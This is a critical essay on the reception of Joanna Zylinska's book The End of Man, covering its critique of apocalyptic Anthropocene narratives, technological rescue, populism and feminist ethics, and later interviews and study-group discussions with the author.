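# Reception and criticism of Joanna Zylinska's "The End of Man: A Feminist Counterapocalypse"

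## What the book argues and how it was published

*The End of Man: A Feminist Counterapocalypse* is a short work of cultural theory about stories of human extinction and the technological rescues that tend to come with them. The University of Minnesota Press published it in 2018. Its author, Joanna Zylinska, is a media philosopher and artist who was professor of new media and communications at Goldsmiths, University of London, when the book appeared. She moved to King's College London in 2021, where her profile page lists her as professor of media philosophy and critical digital practice.

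The title *The End of Man* has two meanings. One is the extinction of the human species, a prophecy whose appeal Zylinska wants to understand. The other is the end of the "White Christian Man" as the main subject of history. She uses "Man" with a capital to mean the supposedly universal human being of Western thought, who on her account was always white, Christian and male. She would welcome the end of this figure's privileged place, and in much of the book she identifies ways he returns to it.

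### The Anthropocene and the apocalypse habit

Zylinska thinks Man comes back through the Anthropocene, a proposed name for the period in which human activity has changed the Earth's systems on a geological scale. Its proponents have dated its start to early farming, to the Industrial Revolution and to the steep rise in population and energy use after 1945. When Zylinska wrote, geologists had not agreed on whether to recognise it as an epoch. In 2024 a specialist subcommission rejected the proposal. The International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS, 2024) approved that result but expected people to go on using the word. *The Battle over the Anthropocene Resumes*, a Hebrew news report (Blizovsky, 2026), gives the subcommission's vote as 12 to 4 against, with two abstentions. In October 2026 four researchers called for an independent inquiry into how the subcommission had reached its decision.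 The scientists involved say they followed the rules.

The book's argument depends little on that dispute. Zylinska is interested in the Anthropocene as a story, and she observes that people tell it for opposite purposes. Some use it to condemn capitalism and others to praise human ingenuity and promote nuclear power or geoengineering, but in her view these versions share a plot.

Zylinska calls that plot an "apocalypse habit", a phrase she borrows from the theologian Catherine Keller, whose *Apocalypse Now and Then* came out in 1996. It means a tendency, mostly unconscious, to tell crises as final endings. Zylinska argues that this leads people to moralise instead of asking who holds power over whom. Eight years later, in *Interview with Benedetta Milani*, Zylinska (2026) expanded on the idea, saying that apocalypse is less a forecast than a way of managing uncertainty, because it reduces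 a complicated process to a neat story of revelation and closure. She added that talk of "collapse" has since replaced talk of apocalypse and serves much the same purpose in a more sober tone.

The pattern is biblical. In the Book of Revelation, the breaking of the sixth seal blackens the sun and moves every mountain and island from its place, while kings and slaves alike hide among the rocks. The New Jerusalem follows, with a river of life and a tree that feeds everyone. Zylinska sees the first half of this story in images of skies dark with fossil-fuel smoke, land collapsing over mines, and the Maldives and the Solomon Islands losing ground to the sea. She offers these as resemblances and does not trace any of them back to Revelation. The second half worries her more, because accounts of the planet's crisis that present themselves as secular and scientific still promise that Man will be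 redeemed by rescue from a "godlike elsewhere".

Zylinska also asks why Man needs redeeming. She draws on the Polish philosopher Wojciech Załuski, a conservative Catholic, who describes a "tragic worldview" in which people know that life ends and cannot reconcile themselves to it. Załuski thinks humans reached this view by outgrowing an earlier sense of being one with nature, and he regards the change as maturity. Zylinska accepts his description but doesn't share his approval. In her reading, Man separates himself by disowning his kinship with women, people of non-binary gender, animals, microbes and fungi, and then feels threatened by all of them.

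### Upgrading the human, or leaving Earth

The book describes two forms of technological rescue. The first is to improve the human being, which Zylinska calls Project Man 2.0. Her main example is *The God Species* (2011) by the journalist Mark Lynas, who had spent years destroying genetically modified crops before he concluded that the green movement was often making matters worse. He now argued for conscious management of the planet with the best available science. Zylinska has little objection to that position, but she objects when Lynas sets aside calls to limit economic growth and adopts the language of scripture.

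Lynas's book opens with the biologist Craig Venter's synthetic genome of 2010, retold as a new Genesis in which Man says "Let there be life". Zylinska replies that Venter's team put a manufactured genome into an existing bacterial cell after removing the cell's own DNA, so they started from something that could already support life. The correction matters to her because the religious language makes this a story of Man against Nature, in which nobody has to ask which people will bear the consequences of intervening in the planet. Lynas calls his remedy a "technofix", a technical remedy for a problem that is also political or social, and she notes that he uses the word without irony. She pictures his future as a paradise for a white Christian Adam, with no Eve.

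Zylinska also criticizes the historian Yuval Noah Harari. His *Homo Deus* (2016) argues that prosperous societies have largely tamed famine, plague and war, which leaves death as the next barrier, and it reports on investors who regard death as a "technical glitch". She grants that Harari mostly describes these ambitions without endorsing them, is sometimes ironic about them, and argues for veganism. But she objects that he follows *Homo sapiens* through time as a discrete thing with a trajectory, which separates the species from the material and political dependencies that sustain it. As a result, she says, a book that looks like a critique of humanism ends by celebrating human cleverness.

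The second form of rescue is to leave Earth. The physicist Stephen Hawking wrote in 2016 that the human race has no future unless it goes into space. Zylinska interprets him using *Hawking Incorporated*, Hélène Mialet's study of how a computer, a speech synthesiser, nurses and assistants produced the public figure of a pure, solitary mind. Mialet treats Hawking as an extreme case of something common among famous scientists, whose wives, secretaries and cleaners are left out of the legend. Zylinska thinks people now tell the same legend about the bold male pioneers who are supposed to lead the way to other planets.

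Her example is Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX. At a congress in Guadalajara in September 2016, Musk said that humanity could stay on Earth and eventually die out, or become a "multi-planetary species", and he proposed a Mars colony of a million people within forty to a hundred years. Zylinska spends more words mocking the shape and upward thrust of the rockets in his slides than discussing his argument. She does not examine its underlying claim that a second settlement would protect the species from a disaster on Earth. She is interested in who gets to go. In her view, extinction at least makes rich and poor equal if everyone dies together, whereas the Silicon Valley version offers an escape to a "god class" and changes nothing for the rest. She sees the same wish to escape in hopes for superintelligent AI and in the idea that we live in a computer simulation.

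### Encystment and populism

Zylinska uses the word "encystment" for proposals to escape without going anywhere. She takes it from the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, whose *Summa Technologiae* she translated into English. Lem imagined a civilisation that receives more information from nature than it can handle and risks losing control of its own stability. It may seal itself into an artificial world, "a world within a world", and so delay its end. Zylinska applies the idea to walls, travel bans and exits from unions, where people fear an overload of human bodies, above all migrants and refugees.

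Zylinska then turns to the nationalist populism of 2016, the year of Brexit and Donald Trump's election. Following the political theorist Francisco Panizza, she treats populism as a way of talking that divides society into "the people" and its enemies, and promises the people deliverance after a journey of sacrifice. She finds the Christian plot of redemption in it even when the politician is not devout. She therefore groups the strongman with the rocket builder. *The End of Man, One More Time* (Zylinska, 2018), a summary for her publisher's blog, presents both as sellers of "outsider solutions". Dominic Boyer and Cymene Howe, hosts of the podcast Cultures of Energy (2019), took this link between Silicon Valley and white supremacist populism to be the book's central argument.

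Following the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, Zylinska argues that centrist parties left voters no real choice about the economy, then morally condemned the anger that resulted. She adds that the same parties condemned populists as xenophobes while adopting parts of their programme, such as immigration control.

The visual theorist Nicholas Mirzoeff had argued that the Anthropocene began with colonial genocide and that racism helps to explain the failure to act on it. Zylinska's boldest suggestion in this part is that the very *talk* of an Anthropocene may have fed white supremacy, by giving people a way to contain their fear that the White Man is dying out. Her evidence is thin, though no published critic seems to have pressed her on it. It comes largely from an *Observer* article for which Sanjiv Bhattacharya interviewed members of the American far right. They spoke of the "looming extinction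 of the white race", but the comparison with melting icecaps, which Zylinska quotes as telling, is Bhattacharya's own. The material clearly shows a similarity between the two kinds of extinction talk. It would take more evidence to show that one influenced the other, though Zylinska does put the idea as a question.

### The feminist counterapocalypse

Zylinska's alternative also starts from Keller, who used "counter-apocalypse" for a way of speaking that is openly somewhat apocalyptic but tries to interrupt the apocalyptic habit by imitating it ironically. This explains much of the book's tone, and why Zylinska titled it *The End of Man* although she wants fewer stories about the end. Her alternative is feminist both in its critique of Man and in its different picture of the self. Drawing on Donna Haraway and Karen Barad, she proposes that relations come first, and that separate things, including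 people, form temporarily within them.

Zylinska takes her example from the anthropologist Anna Lowenhaupt Tsing. In *The Mushroom at the End of the World* (2015), Tsing follows the matsutake, a delicacy in Japan, to the places where traders now source it. In the forests of Oregon, the pickers include immigrants from Cambodia and Laos as well as white Americans who have left regular employment, some by choice and some not. Both the pickers and the forests live with precarity, which Tsing defines as "life without the promise of stability". Zylinska's argument depends on Tsing's claim that precarity is the condition of our time, not an exception that befalls the unlucky. In Tsing's account, stability and steady progress were the exception, or a dream.

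The book then uses precarity to explain what a person is. For Tsing, being precarious means being vulnerable to others, and encounters with others change us whether or not we agree to them. She calls this "contamination" and means it partly as praise, since no species survives without collaborating across differences. Zylinska concludes that the self does not have to open itself to others, because they are already in it.

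Zylinska then draws on two philosophers to explain why people should care about others. Emmanuel Levinas held that ethics begins when another person's vulnerable face confronts me with a demand, a kind of accusation, to justify my comfort while they are in danger. Judith Butler took this up in *Precarious Life* (2004) and extended it to war victims, refugees and those whom the media present as enemies. Butler also argues that everyone is precarious but social arrangements make some people far more so, and that those who deny their own precarity tend to draw lines of race, class, gender or ability between themselves and others. Zylinska concedes that both thinkers have human faces and voices in mind, but she thinks their ethics can extend beyond humans because it has already abandoned the idea of the self-sufficient individual. In this she sides with critical posthumanism, which rejects the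 idea of the human as a separate, self-contained being.

For Zylinska, accepting vulnerability does not mean being nice to everybody or welcoming every intrusion, such as cancer cells. She also holds that people cannot step outside the human point of view, and she dismisses attempts to think like a bat. Humans still divide the world into things and give those things value, so they are responsible for the divisions. Her image for this is the philosopher Isabelle Stengers's version of Gaia, an Earth that intrudes on human plans and is indifferent to them rather than motherly. The hope that goes with it is for what Tsing calls "good-enough" worlds, which are always imperfect and open to revision. Zylinska says near the start of the book that she offers no large-scale solutions to ecological problems, and she insists in her blog summary that a counterapocalypse would not be "anti-technological".

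### What she does not mean by "the end of man"

Zylinska responds more than once to the suspicion that a book with this title must be an attack on men. One part is titled "Men Repair the World for Me", after Rebecca Solnit's essay "Men Explain Things to Me". In it, she notes that the scientific working group on the Anthropocene had one woman among its 29 listed members in 2014, which led Kate Raworth of the *Guardian* to propose the name "Manthropocene". Zylinska objects more to the gendered way the story is told, with its saviours and its confidence in fixing things, than to the sex of whoever tells it. She remarks that she would rather quote Barack Obama than Sarah Palin on healthcare.

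Hanna Rosin's *The End of Men* (2012) argues that women are better suited to a service economy. Zylinska calls this argument pernicious because Rosin presents the results of political decisions as if they were natural selection. Zylinska cites figures for male suicide in Britain and the United States, and follows the Italian philosopher Franco "Bifo" Berardi in connecting such deaths with the loss of secure work and of the old heroic roles. She writes that her book is not "men-bashing" and that a reign of women would not guarantee a happy society either. In an interview with Leslie Carol Roberts for The Believer's *Eco-Thoughts*, she said that she neither predicts nor desires "the extinction of all white men".

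### A short book in a fast series

The book has 69 small pages, divided into ten short parts. Zylinska assembled it from conference papers, panel discussions and art projects, and she first wrote the part on the counterapocalypse as a catalogue essay for an exhibition at the University of Florida. The press also put her text online, free to read under a Creative Commons licence.

*The End of Man* is number 24 in Forerunners, a series the press launched in 2014. Danielle Kasprzak (2013), then an associate editor there, had announced the series as a home for ideas scholars were trying out on Twitter, Facebook and blogs, where posts are hard to find after a few months. She wanted works of 15,000 to 25,000 words and promised to publish them within months of submission, with formal peer review and professional editing. In a later press release, quoted by the media theorist Jussi Parikka (2014),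 Kasprzak describes the books as "more speculative than traditional monographs" and ready in twelve weeks instead of twelve months.

Because the series publishes quickly, some readers have assumed that its books are not peer-reviewed. When Roberts suggested this in The Believer, Zylinska corrected her, saying that the books are peer-reviewed but belong to a "grey literature" somewhere between academic research, exploration and speculation. In The End of Man, Zylinska says she adopts the series' "lighthearted style" and calls her approach ironic.

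The companion film, *Exit Man*, is six minutes long. Black-and-white photographs, including some of toy animals and old skulls, dissolve into one another while an electronically altered voice speaks a text Zylinska adapted from the book. She calls the collection behind it a "local museum of the Anthropocene". Her reason for making a film comes from Mirzoeff's argument that the Anthropocene is too vast in time for anyone to see and that the usual pictures of it pacify viewers. Those pictures typically show polar bears on melting ice or factories pouring out smoke. Zylinska, who took a master's degree in photography when she was already a professor, wanted images that would let people "unsee" themselves. Readers can reach the film through a link or a QR code in the book, and she is just as happy for them to start with the film.

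## Responses to its critique of apocalypse and to its brevity

Most published responses to *The End of Man* are conversations with Zylinska. There are three interviews, a podcast episode, a preface to a translation and a group discussion, nearly all friendly. No full review in an academic journal has turned up in English or Spanish, so the book still lacks an independent assessment long enough to develop disagreements with it.

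### Who responded, and how close they were to the author

The earliest interview appeared around the time of publication on CCCB Lab, the online magazine of a cultural centre in Barcelona. It is barely a response to the book, because the interviewer mainly wanted to discuss Zylinska's *Minimal Ethics for the Anthropocene* (2014) and asked about the counterapocalypse as a project Zylinska had mentioned at a festival in September 2017. She described it as a "little book" she had recently finished.

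Dominic Boyer and Cymene Howe discussed the book with Zylinska on their podcast, Cultures of Energy, in July 2019, calling it "excellent" and her "brilliant". They were informed readers and likely to be sympathetic, since they have written about wind power in southern Mexico and run the podcast because they believe the arts and humanities can help with problems like climate change.

Leslie Carol Roberts's undated interview with Zylinska in *The Believer* is most likely from late 2019. In it, Zylinska calls an essay by the novelist Jonathan Franzen "recent", and the *New Yorker* published that essay in September 2019. The German online magazine *Mythos-Magazin* published Benedetta Milani's interview with Zylinska in May 2026. Milani's questions follow the book almost part by part and develop its ideas, hardly ever challenging them.

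Gabriela Méndez Cota's *Feminismo del fin* introduced the 2022 Chilean translation. It is warm throughout, as prefaces usually are, but it is also the most searching account of what Zylinska was trying to do. Méndez Cota also belongs to a Mexican study group and opened its conversation with Zylinska in July 2024, which is recorded in *El fin del hombre* (Zylinska and Grupo de Estudios sobre lo Inconsciente, 2025). The members asked Zylinska harder questions than any interviewer had.

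### Doom stories and denial

Roberts valued the book as a fresh answer to the "we are all doomed" position, which she associated with male ecological philosophers. Such an answer can make ecological danger sound invented, but Zylinska told her that challenging stories of apocalypse is not the same as denying climate change or ignoring ecological destruction. She said that many prophets of doom care more about selling a technofix or a "Great Idea" than about finding workable ways to live together, and she extended this suspicion to people who talk of building a superintelligence. She also objected to the "us" in stories about the end of us all, because many peoples have already gone through extinction, by environmental or political means.

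This works as a reply to the charge of denial. Someone can accept every measurement of rising seas and still object when a writer concludes from those measurements that the end is settled. Martin Savransky draws the distinction more sharply in *Counter-apocalyptic beginnings* (2021). He takes the word from Keller, as Zylinska did, and his article is better treated as a parallel than as a response to her. In his terms, an anti-apocalyptic writer dismisses talk of the end as fear-mongering, while a counter-apocalyptic writer accepts that things are ending and asks whose world it is. He starts from the Martinican poet Aimé Césaire, who wrote that the end of the world was the only thing worth beginning, and argues that the end of an extractive Euro-American way of life would not be the end of everything.

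Savransky also discusses a specific case, a fishing ban on the Ugandan side of Lake Victoria that was supposed to protect food security and save the Nile perch from extinction. Drawing on an ethnographer's account, he argues that this appeal to survival eroded other ways of living by the lake. Even readers who disagree with him about the ban can see from this example who lost what.

Zylinska's account of the harm is more psychological. She told Roberts that apocalyptic stories are "disabling" because they let people "wallow" in a catastrophe at a distance, on a screen. She had made a similar complaint to CCCB Lab about the many exhibitions on the Anthropocene. Her example in The Believer is Franzen, who opens his essay by announcing that the climate apocalypse is coming and that nobody can prevent it. She nominated the essay for the "Men Explain the World to Me 2.0 prize". The joke is good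 but slightly unfair, because Franzen goes on to recommend looking after particular places, species and communities, which is fairly close to the "good-enough" worlds she takes from Tsing.

None of Zylinska's interviewers asked for evidence of her claim that doom stories make their audiences passive, and some of what she told Roberts suggests otherwise. She spoke with some approval of the protest movement Extinction Rebellion. She thought it had succeeded partly because it was reluctant to attack capitalism and concentrated on planetary survival, though she doubted that this would be enough in the long run. If she is right about that success, a story about extinction got a lot of people to act. By 2026 she was saying herself that apocalypse had "mobilized fear and urgency". This leaves her with the narrower and more defensible claim that apocalyptic stories can move people but tend to move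 them toward a rescue that somebody else has designed.

Boyer and Howe were interested in the history of apocalyptic thinking and its promises of salvation by men, and asked whether the counterapocalypse had room for play and laughter. They also put populism at the centre of the book, which gave politics more weight than Zylinska does when she says her purpose is ultimately to break the apocalypse habit. Milani found "encystment" a compelling explanation of how apocalyptic language feeds populism and hard borders, and wanted to extend the book's argument to the fear of ageing. Zylinska agreed that the argument should include ageing. She described it as a part of life inseparable from loss, and warned feminists against romanticising the wisdom that may come with it.

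In the preface, Méndez Cota, unlike the interviewers, connects a recent surge of talk about the Anthropocene in the Latin American humanities with one about feminism in global popular culture. She suggests that the two may share an apocalyptic sensibility, a mixture of longing, horror, panic and affirmation. On this reading, the counterapocalypse invites people to live with that mixture and find some joy in it, or at least to stop being melancholy about the limits of Western modernity. The suggestion is uncomfortable for a feminist book, because Zylinska finds apocalypticism in Hanna Rosin but otherwise looks for it mostly in men.

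### From apocalypse to collapse

When Zylinska told Milani that collapse has replaced apocalypse, she also distinguished the feelings each produces. Apocalypse was frightening and urgent, she said, but it promised transcendence. Talk of collapse more often produces anxiety, fatigue and resignation, and tends to be presented as science. In her view, both are ways of insisting that the future is already fixed, which leaves little room for political action. She herself says that the world has always been collapsing, though different groups have felt it at different times and with different force.

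Zylinska's film */collapse* (2026) reworks the tropes of a Reddit forum of the same name, where she finds a mood of "sober resignation". She gives the film no narrative closure. She told Milani that she wants to "resensitize" people to these stories and is not interested in reassuring them.

This change matters more to the 2018 argument than either of them acknowledged. In the book, Zylinska relied on both halves of the Book of Revelation, and the second half, which promises rescue, let her connect fear for the climate with rockets to Mars. Collapse, as she now describes it, promises no rescue, and a person resigned to the end of industrial civilisation is not expecting Elon Musk to prevent it. Her argument that stories of doom prepare the way for a saviour therefore doesn't apply to collapse, though her objection to certainty still does.

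In the same interview, however, Zylinska still finds saviours in Silicon Valley, which she describes as full of promises of immortality and escape. This looks more like the old story splitting into catastrophe and salvation, each now told by different people, than like one story displacing another. The book partly anticipates this split when Zylinska remarks that technology billionaires had been fairly quiet about climate change, and that their optimism sat badly with Anthropocene gloom even if it was "arguably the offshoot" of it. She did not tell Milani how far collapse has replaced apocalypse, and the change is hard to date because Franzen's 2019 essay, which she treated as apocalyptic, already had no redeemer.

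### Why the book is short, and what that costs

Nobody seems to have complained in print about the book's length. Roberts praised it as "succinct" and described its thinking as intense. An anonymous reader on a social reading site came closest to a complaint, giving Zylinska's *End of Man* (2018) four stars and praising the film but finding the text harder than necessary, with fancy words where plain ones would do. One anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the text is difficult, partly because it is so compressed. In about a page on the "tragic worldview", Zylinska covers thinkers from Homer to Camus, then Epicurean hedonism, Stoicism, Buddhism and Gilles Deleuze.

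Méndez Cota offers the best defence, that the book's smallness is deliberate. According to the preface, Zylinska avoids systems because thinking that accepts its own limits has to give up the philosopher's wish for totality and work through "minimal" interventions. A big book that explained everything would sound much like the Man she criticises. Zylinska supports this reading by saying that *The End of Man* shares its "minimalism of form" with *Minimal Ethics*, itself a set of "shards" modelled on Theodor Adorno's *Minima Moralia*. She told the Mexican study group that her way of arguing was "ligera, seria pero ligera" (light, serious but light).

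The defence suits the book's ethics better than its history. Zylinska told CCCB Lab that she did not want to hand down ten commandments, and a short, open-ended form fits that aim. But the form doesn't excuse thin evidence for a causal claim. The choice of series is also odd, because she said in the same interview that she put ethics before politics to slow down our response to the planet's problems, and the series is designed for speed.

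Zylinska warns her readers that she will not make a detailed critique of the various positions on the Anthropocene and that her aims are "more modest". This limits how far she will go into each subject, but the list of subjects she will cover is still long. It includes scarce resources, ageing populations, artificial intelligence, research into immortality, the war on terror, right-wing populism, the refugee crisis, Trump and Brexit.

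Her other admission, that she risks painting in "rather thick brushstrokes", introduces one list of populist causes, though it can be mistaken for a comment on the whole book. She gives roughly a clause each to Viktor Orbán's refusal of the European Union's migrant plan, the Alternative für Deutschland's campaign against Islam, the Austrian Freedom Party's hostility to Brussels and the Brexit vote. She wants these examples to show that populists can tell the Christian story of redemption without being religious, but they mostly show that the movements have similar enemies. A speech or slogan promising deliverance after sacrifice would better support her claim than the general formula she supplies from the literature on populism.

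Zylinska's accepted manuscript also shows small signs of haste. It dates Anders Breivik's murders in Norway to August 2012, the month a court convicted him, but he committed them in July 2011.

### The white-supremacism passage

Brevity most weakens Zylinska's suggestion that talk of the Anthropocene has fed white supremacy. After setting out Mirzoeff's view, she asks, "But what if the situation was even more scandalous than that?" In a second "what if" she calls the Anthropocene, as a "proposition and discourse", "fodder" for white supremacist tendencies.

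Both sentences are questions, and a fair critic should treat them that way. But the next sentence begins "It is therefore interesting" and introduces Bhattacharya's comparison with melting icecaps as though it followed from an established result. Zylinska then turns to the far right's own remedy, separate territories for separate "tribes", and identifies it as encystment. She never returns to whether the answer to her question is yes.

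No published critic has made the objections that follow. Zylinska's main scholarly source, Mirzoeff's essay, supports a different claim, as she acknowledges. None of the remarks she quotes from Bhattacharya's interviewees mentions the climate, geology or the Anthropocene. The interviewees complain about the "systematic browbeating of the white male", which is a grievance about status.

The proposal is also ambiguous, because Zylinska calls the discourse fodder but then explains this as a way of "containing" a fear. Feeding a movement is different from calming a fear, and the two may involve different people. She could mean that white supremacists picked up the idea and used it, or that the idea comforts a wider public by turning the decline of one kind of man into the fate of a whole species.

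If she means that white supremacists used the idea of the Anthropocene, a longer argument would have to show them doing so and account for the dates. The American eugenicist Madison Grant published *The Passing of the Great Race* in 1916, and the chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer put forward the word "Anthropocene" in 2000, so at most the concept could have strengthened an existing fear of white extinction or given it new words. Some evidence of roughly the right kind appeared after the book was published, when the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019 called himself an eco-fascist in his manifesto. But this connects racism with environmental fears in general, and is little evidence that a geological term had any influence.

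Other scholars trace reactionary politics to ecological damage or to fossil fuels. Christopher F. Julien argues in the journal *Krisis* that the disruption brought by climate and ecological collapse provokes ecofascist and "ecomodern" resistance in defence of the advantages of Whiteness. The political scientist Cara Daggett coined the word "petromasculinity". Radio Web MACBA, in its notes to a podcast with her, describes it as an account of how fossil fuels have propped up patriarchal order and how the far right channels climate anxiety into authoritarian desires. In both accounts people have something to defend, whether or not the far right has heard of the Anthropocene. Zylinska would have to show what talk of the Anthropocene adds to these pressures.

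If Zylinska means that the idea comforts a wider public, she needs evidence from scientists and journalists who write about the Anthropocene and from their readers, not interviews with extremists. She would also have to account for those who use the concept against the White Man, such as Mirzoeff, and for the rival names she mentions, such as Capitalocene and Plantationocene, which theorists proposed to bring inequality back into view. This version of her claim is more promising, and her criticism of Lynas already contains some material for it, but she doesn't apply that material to the question.

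## Feminist questions about patriarchy, ethics and politics

On 3 July 2024, Zylinska spoke over Zoom with the Grupo de Estudios sobre lo Inconsciente, a Mexican study group that includes Méndez Cota and meets about once a month to read about psychoanalysis and politics. The conversation went online in October 2025 and appeared in issue 71 of the journal *Debate Feminista* in 2026. Seven members took part, including an ethnographer, a psychoanalytic clinician and an artist. They were trying to work out what "sexual difference" means now that, for example, trans people are claiming rights. In the tradition they read, the term means that being sexed shapes what it is to be a subject at all, rather than being one trait among others.

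Méndez Cota began by calling the book "peculiar". She thought it did not obviously belong to mainstream feminism and paid a lot of attention to masculinity. Zylinska answered that she wanted to write about the planet's crises without melancholy or arrogance, and to be a feminist without anchoring her argument in identity politics.

### Patriarchy and harm to men

Rodrigo Parrini came to the book through fieldwork on Mexico's border with Guatemala. In 2012 the queer people Parrini was working with there began to complain that "ya no había hombres" (there were no men any more). Parrini first took this to mean that a kind of masculinity they desired had disappeared. After reading Zylinska, Parrini thought these people might also be mourning Man with a capital M, although nobody on that border talks about the Anthropocene.

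Parrini then pointed out, at least partly as praise, that Zylinska uses neither "sexual difference" nor "patriarchy", although many Latin American feminists base their whole politics on the concept of patriarchy. Parrini argued that anyone who speaks of patriarchy assumes that Man and ordinary men still exist in a settled form, protected by the figure of the father. Parrini thinks they no longer do, so part of feminism is fighting figures that no longer exist in that form, though whatever has replaced the old order may be no better. "The end of man" might therefore open up a map of gender relations that had become too fixed. But Parrini also acknowledged that the map had historical depth and a clear view of the future, and asked what a feminism without identity politics could offer instead.

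Parrini is right about Zylinska's own concepts, though Zylinska does use the word "patriarchy" when she criticises Hanna Rosin for treating it as a competition between the sexes with only one winner. She calls this a "limited understanding" but doesn't offer a fuller one.

Zylinska replied to Parrini that masculinist "epistemic violence" takes the place of patriarchy in her thinking, meaning the harm that comes from a masculinist way of organising philosophical concepts, including the concept of the human. She finds this idea more powerful and more open than patriarchy because it lets her discuss the violence men commit, the violence they suffer and the violence they do to themselves in Man's name. She expected some people to object that this treats the harms as equivalent, and replied that recognising men's suffering does not mean abandoning the analysis of structural problems. She mentioned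 as a model Julia Ebner's *Going Mainstream* (2023), which includes research on incels, young men in online communities who believe they cannot attract women and are often hostile to them. Zylinska admired Ebner for studying these men attentively while keeping her feminism.

The substitution has a drawback, though no published critic seems to have raised it. Patriarchy is a claim about how institutions work, including who owns property, who does the unpaid work and whom the courts believe. Epistemic violence is a claim about concepts, so it takes a further argument to connect it to those institutions. Zylinska named femicide among the crises of the present. The concept of patriarchy can connect a man who kills his wife with the police who do not investigate, whose inaction "masculinist thinking" explains less directly.

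The worry about equivalence also has some basis. Berardi, whose account of male suicide Zylinska follows, also sees mass shootings as a sign of a self-destructive tendency in masculinity. Zylinska insists that he is not equating terrorist attacks with the deaths of distressed workers. But that passage does not mention the people the gunmen shot, and a writer who began with power would have had to include them.

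Other feminists who write about the Anthropocene still use the word "patriarchy." Walton (2020), in *Feminism's Critique of the Anthropocene*, quotes the Lubicon Cree activist Melina Laboucan-Massimo, who names patriarchy alongside capitalism, colonization and imperialism as systems of dominance. Laboucan-Massimo has drawn attention to violence against Indigenous women in northern Alberta communities where companies extract resources. She uses "patriarchy" to describe an existing problem, one that connects how people treat women with how they treat land. Walton does not think the word is enough, since destroying patriarchy would not by itself save the planet.

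### Sexual difference

Zylinska told the group that sexual difference was not part of her vocabulary and that for feminist philosophers in England it belonged "a bit to the nineties". She was slightly ashamed of this. She had used the concept earlier, under the influence of the philosopher Luce Irigaray, and she admitted that dropping an idea because it looks dated is not very intellectual.

This idea still appears briefly in the book, where Zylinska writes that Man achieves his status by "sacrificing sexual and biological difference that is always more than one". It is therefore part of her account of where Man comes from, even though she never develops it.

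Zenia Yébenes noticed sexual difference in the background and offered an account of it that suits Zylinska better. For Yébenes, sexual difference is a reminder that we come from others, not all of them human, and that we will die, as many things do every day with little consequence. She suspected that a lot of anxiety about the Anthropocene is really a difficulty with death. Zylinska said she could accept sexual difference in this sense, as an opening towards living with other organisms such as microbes. This was a change from her position earlier in the conversation, but an easy one, because the term as Yébenes used it had rather little to do with sex.

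Eva Alcántara, who has studied intersexuality for twenty years, brought the discussion back to bodies. Alcántara has recently come across several documents in Mexico that ask doctors to record a person's biological sex as male, female or intersex. Although this may look inclusive, Alcántara objected that the intersex community had not asked for it and that it reinforces the binary by grouping everything else into a third category. Alcántara also wanted to know where Zylinska stood on Judith Butler's *Who's Afraid of Gender?* (2024), in which Butler asks what kind of fantasy gender has become to gather so many fears.

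Zylinska replied, following Butler, that no body really matches the norm and that intersex bodies make the norm's limits visible. She said that churches, schools and families often become hysterical in defending the norm because they want to hide how fragile it is. She described how doctors decide on an intersex baby's gender in the first days of life, sometimes before telling the family, and called this the beginning of "the violence of normality". In her view, everybody suffers from the restrictions of gender, but some bodies are far more exposed than others. This is a better defence against the charge of equivalence than the one she gave Parrini, because here she explains how the harms differ. She did not say whether she was for or against the third box.

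### From ethics to politics

Axel Rivera asked how an ethics of vulnerability could ever enter politics, since the two are separate domains and do not always translate into each other. Rivera thought the book left this question unresolved.

Zylinska said she never meant to offer ethics as a solution to the world's crises. She understands it as second-order reflection on the values people already hold. Following Levinas, she places ethics before politics, as the condition for any horizon of justice. In her view, it cannot be a list of principles, partly because people already have plenty of codes and partly because only some postgraduates "and a study group" would adopt a new one. She said real change happens in politics, above all in policy, where general aims become laws and institutions. She also sees activism as an effective route to change, though she doesn't think everyone has to become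 an activist.

By explaining her ethics this way, Zylinska concedes most of Rivera's point. Saying that ethics comes before politics shows what a demand for justice rests on, but not which demands to make. Two people can both accept that they are vulnerable, yet one may vote to admit refugees and the other to keep them out. Zylinska would probably answer that the second voter is denying a vulnerability shared with the refugees, but a frightened person may feel vulnerable all the time. She had also promised more in the book than she now claimed, calling precarity a "political horizon" and wanting a "drive for justice" that works here on Earth.

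Zylinska came closest to a practical answer when Alix Almendra spoke about listening to migrants and asylum seekers in Mexico, most of them from Central America. Almendra raised Didier Fassin's idea of "humanitarian reason", a way of governing crises that he regards as covertly Christian. She wondered if it belonged with stories of the Anthropocene and the end of the world, since it too calls on a great power to repair the damage.

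Zylinska answered that for much of history only some people had counted as fully human, and that appeals to protect borders still persuade most populations more than appeals to humanity. She recommended Agnieszka Holland's film *Green Border* (2023), about refugees stranded between Belarus and Poland. She admired it for examining the thin line between wanting to help and narcissism without letting viewers settle for "it's complicated". People have to take a position, she said, and the activists in the film do. The film shows Levinas's ethics in action, because a stranger makes a demand and somebody answers it. But Zylinska did not say what asylum policy should follow from this, although she had just told Rivera that change had to happen in policy.

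Another of Zylinska's answers makes Rivera's problem worse. Yébenes observed that Zylinska asks philosophers for humility, whereas our model of politics tends towards megalomania and control. Zylinska agreed, saying that most politicians now seem like sociopaths, not just the populists, and that perhaps nobody can succeed in politics without giving up empathy. Nobody in the group pointed out that, if she is right, real change happens in politics, which shuts out people who live by her ethics.

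Yébenes suggested a way around this through *aisthesis*, or sense perception. Yébenes said that people will no longer sit through a three-hour argument, so they have to learn to perceive the world differently. Zylinska makes films for much the same reason, but she gave an example of why this is not enough. The Soviet photographer Aleksandr Rodchenko hoped that strange camera angles would change how people saw the world, but Leni Riefenstahl, who made films for the Nazis, used bold angles too. A new way of seeing therefore also needs some regard for other people, and Zylinska's "minimal" proposal was to learn that others exist, see differently and want different things.

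By 2026 Zylinska was making a more modest claim, telling Benedetta Milani that it "remains an open question" whether feminist theory can reverse hostile politics on its own. She still thought it could annoy strongmen, especially through mockery, because they fear being laughed at. That may be true, but she gave no example of a strongman whom mockery had weakened.

### Does she need populism?

Rivera also suspected that Zylinska was fighting populism with more populism. Mouffe and Ernesto Laclau, another political theorist Zylinska draws on, defend populism as a kind of politics that the left can use as well as the right. Rivera counts all populism among the masculinist stories that Zylinska rejects, because every version simplifies reality and has "we, the people" making a new and better world.

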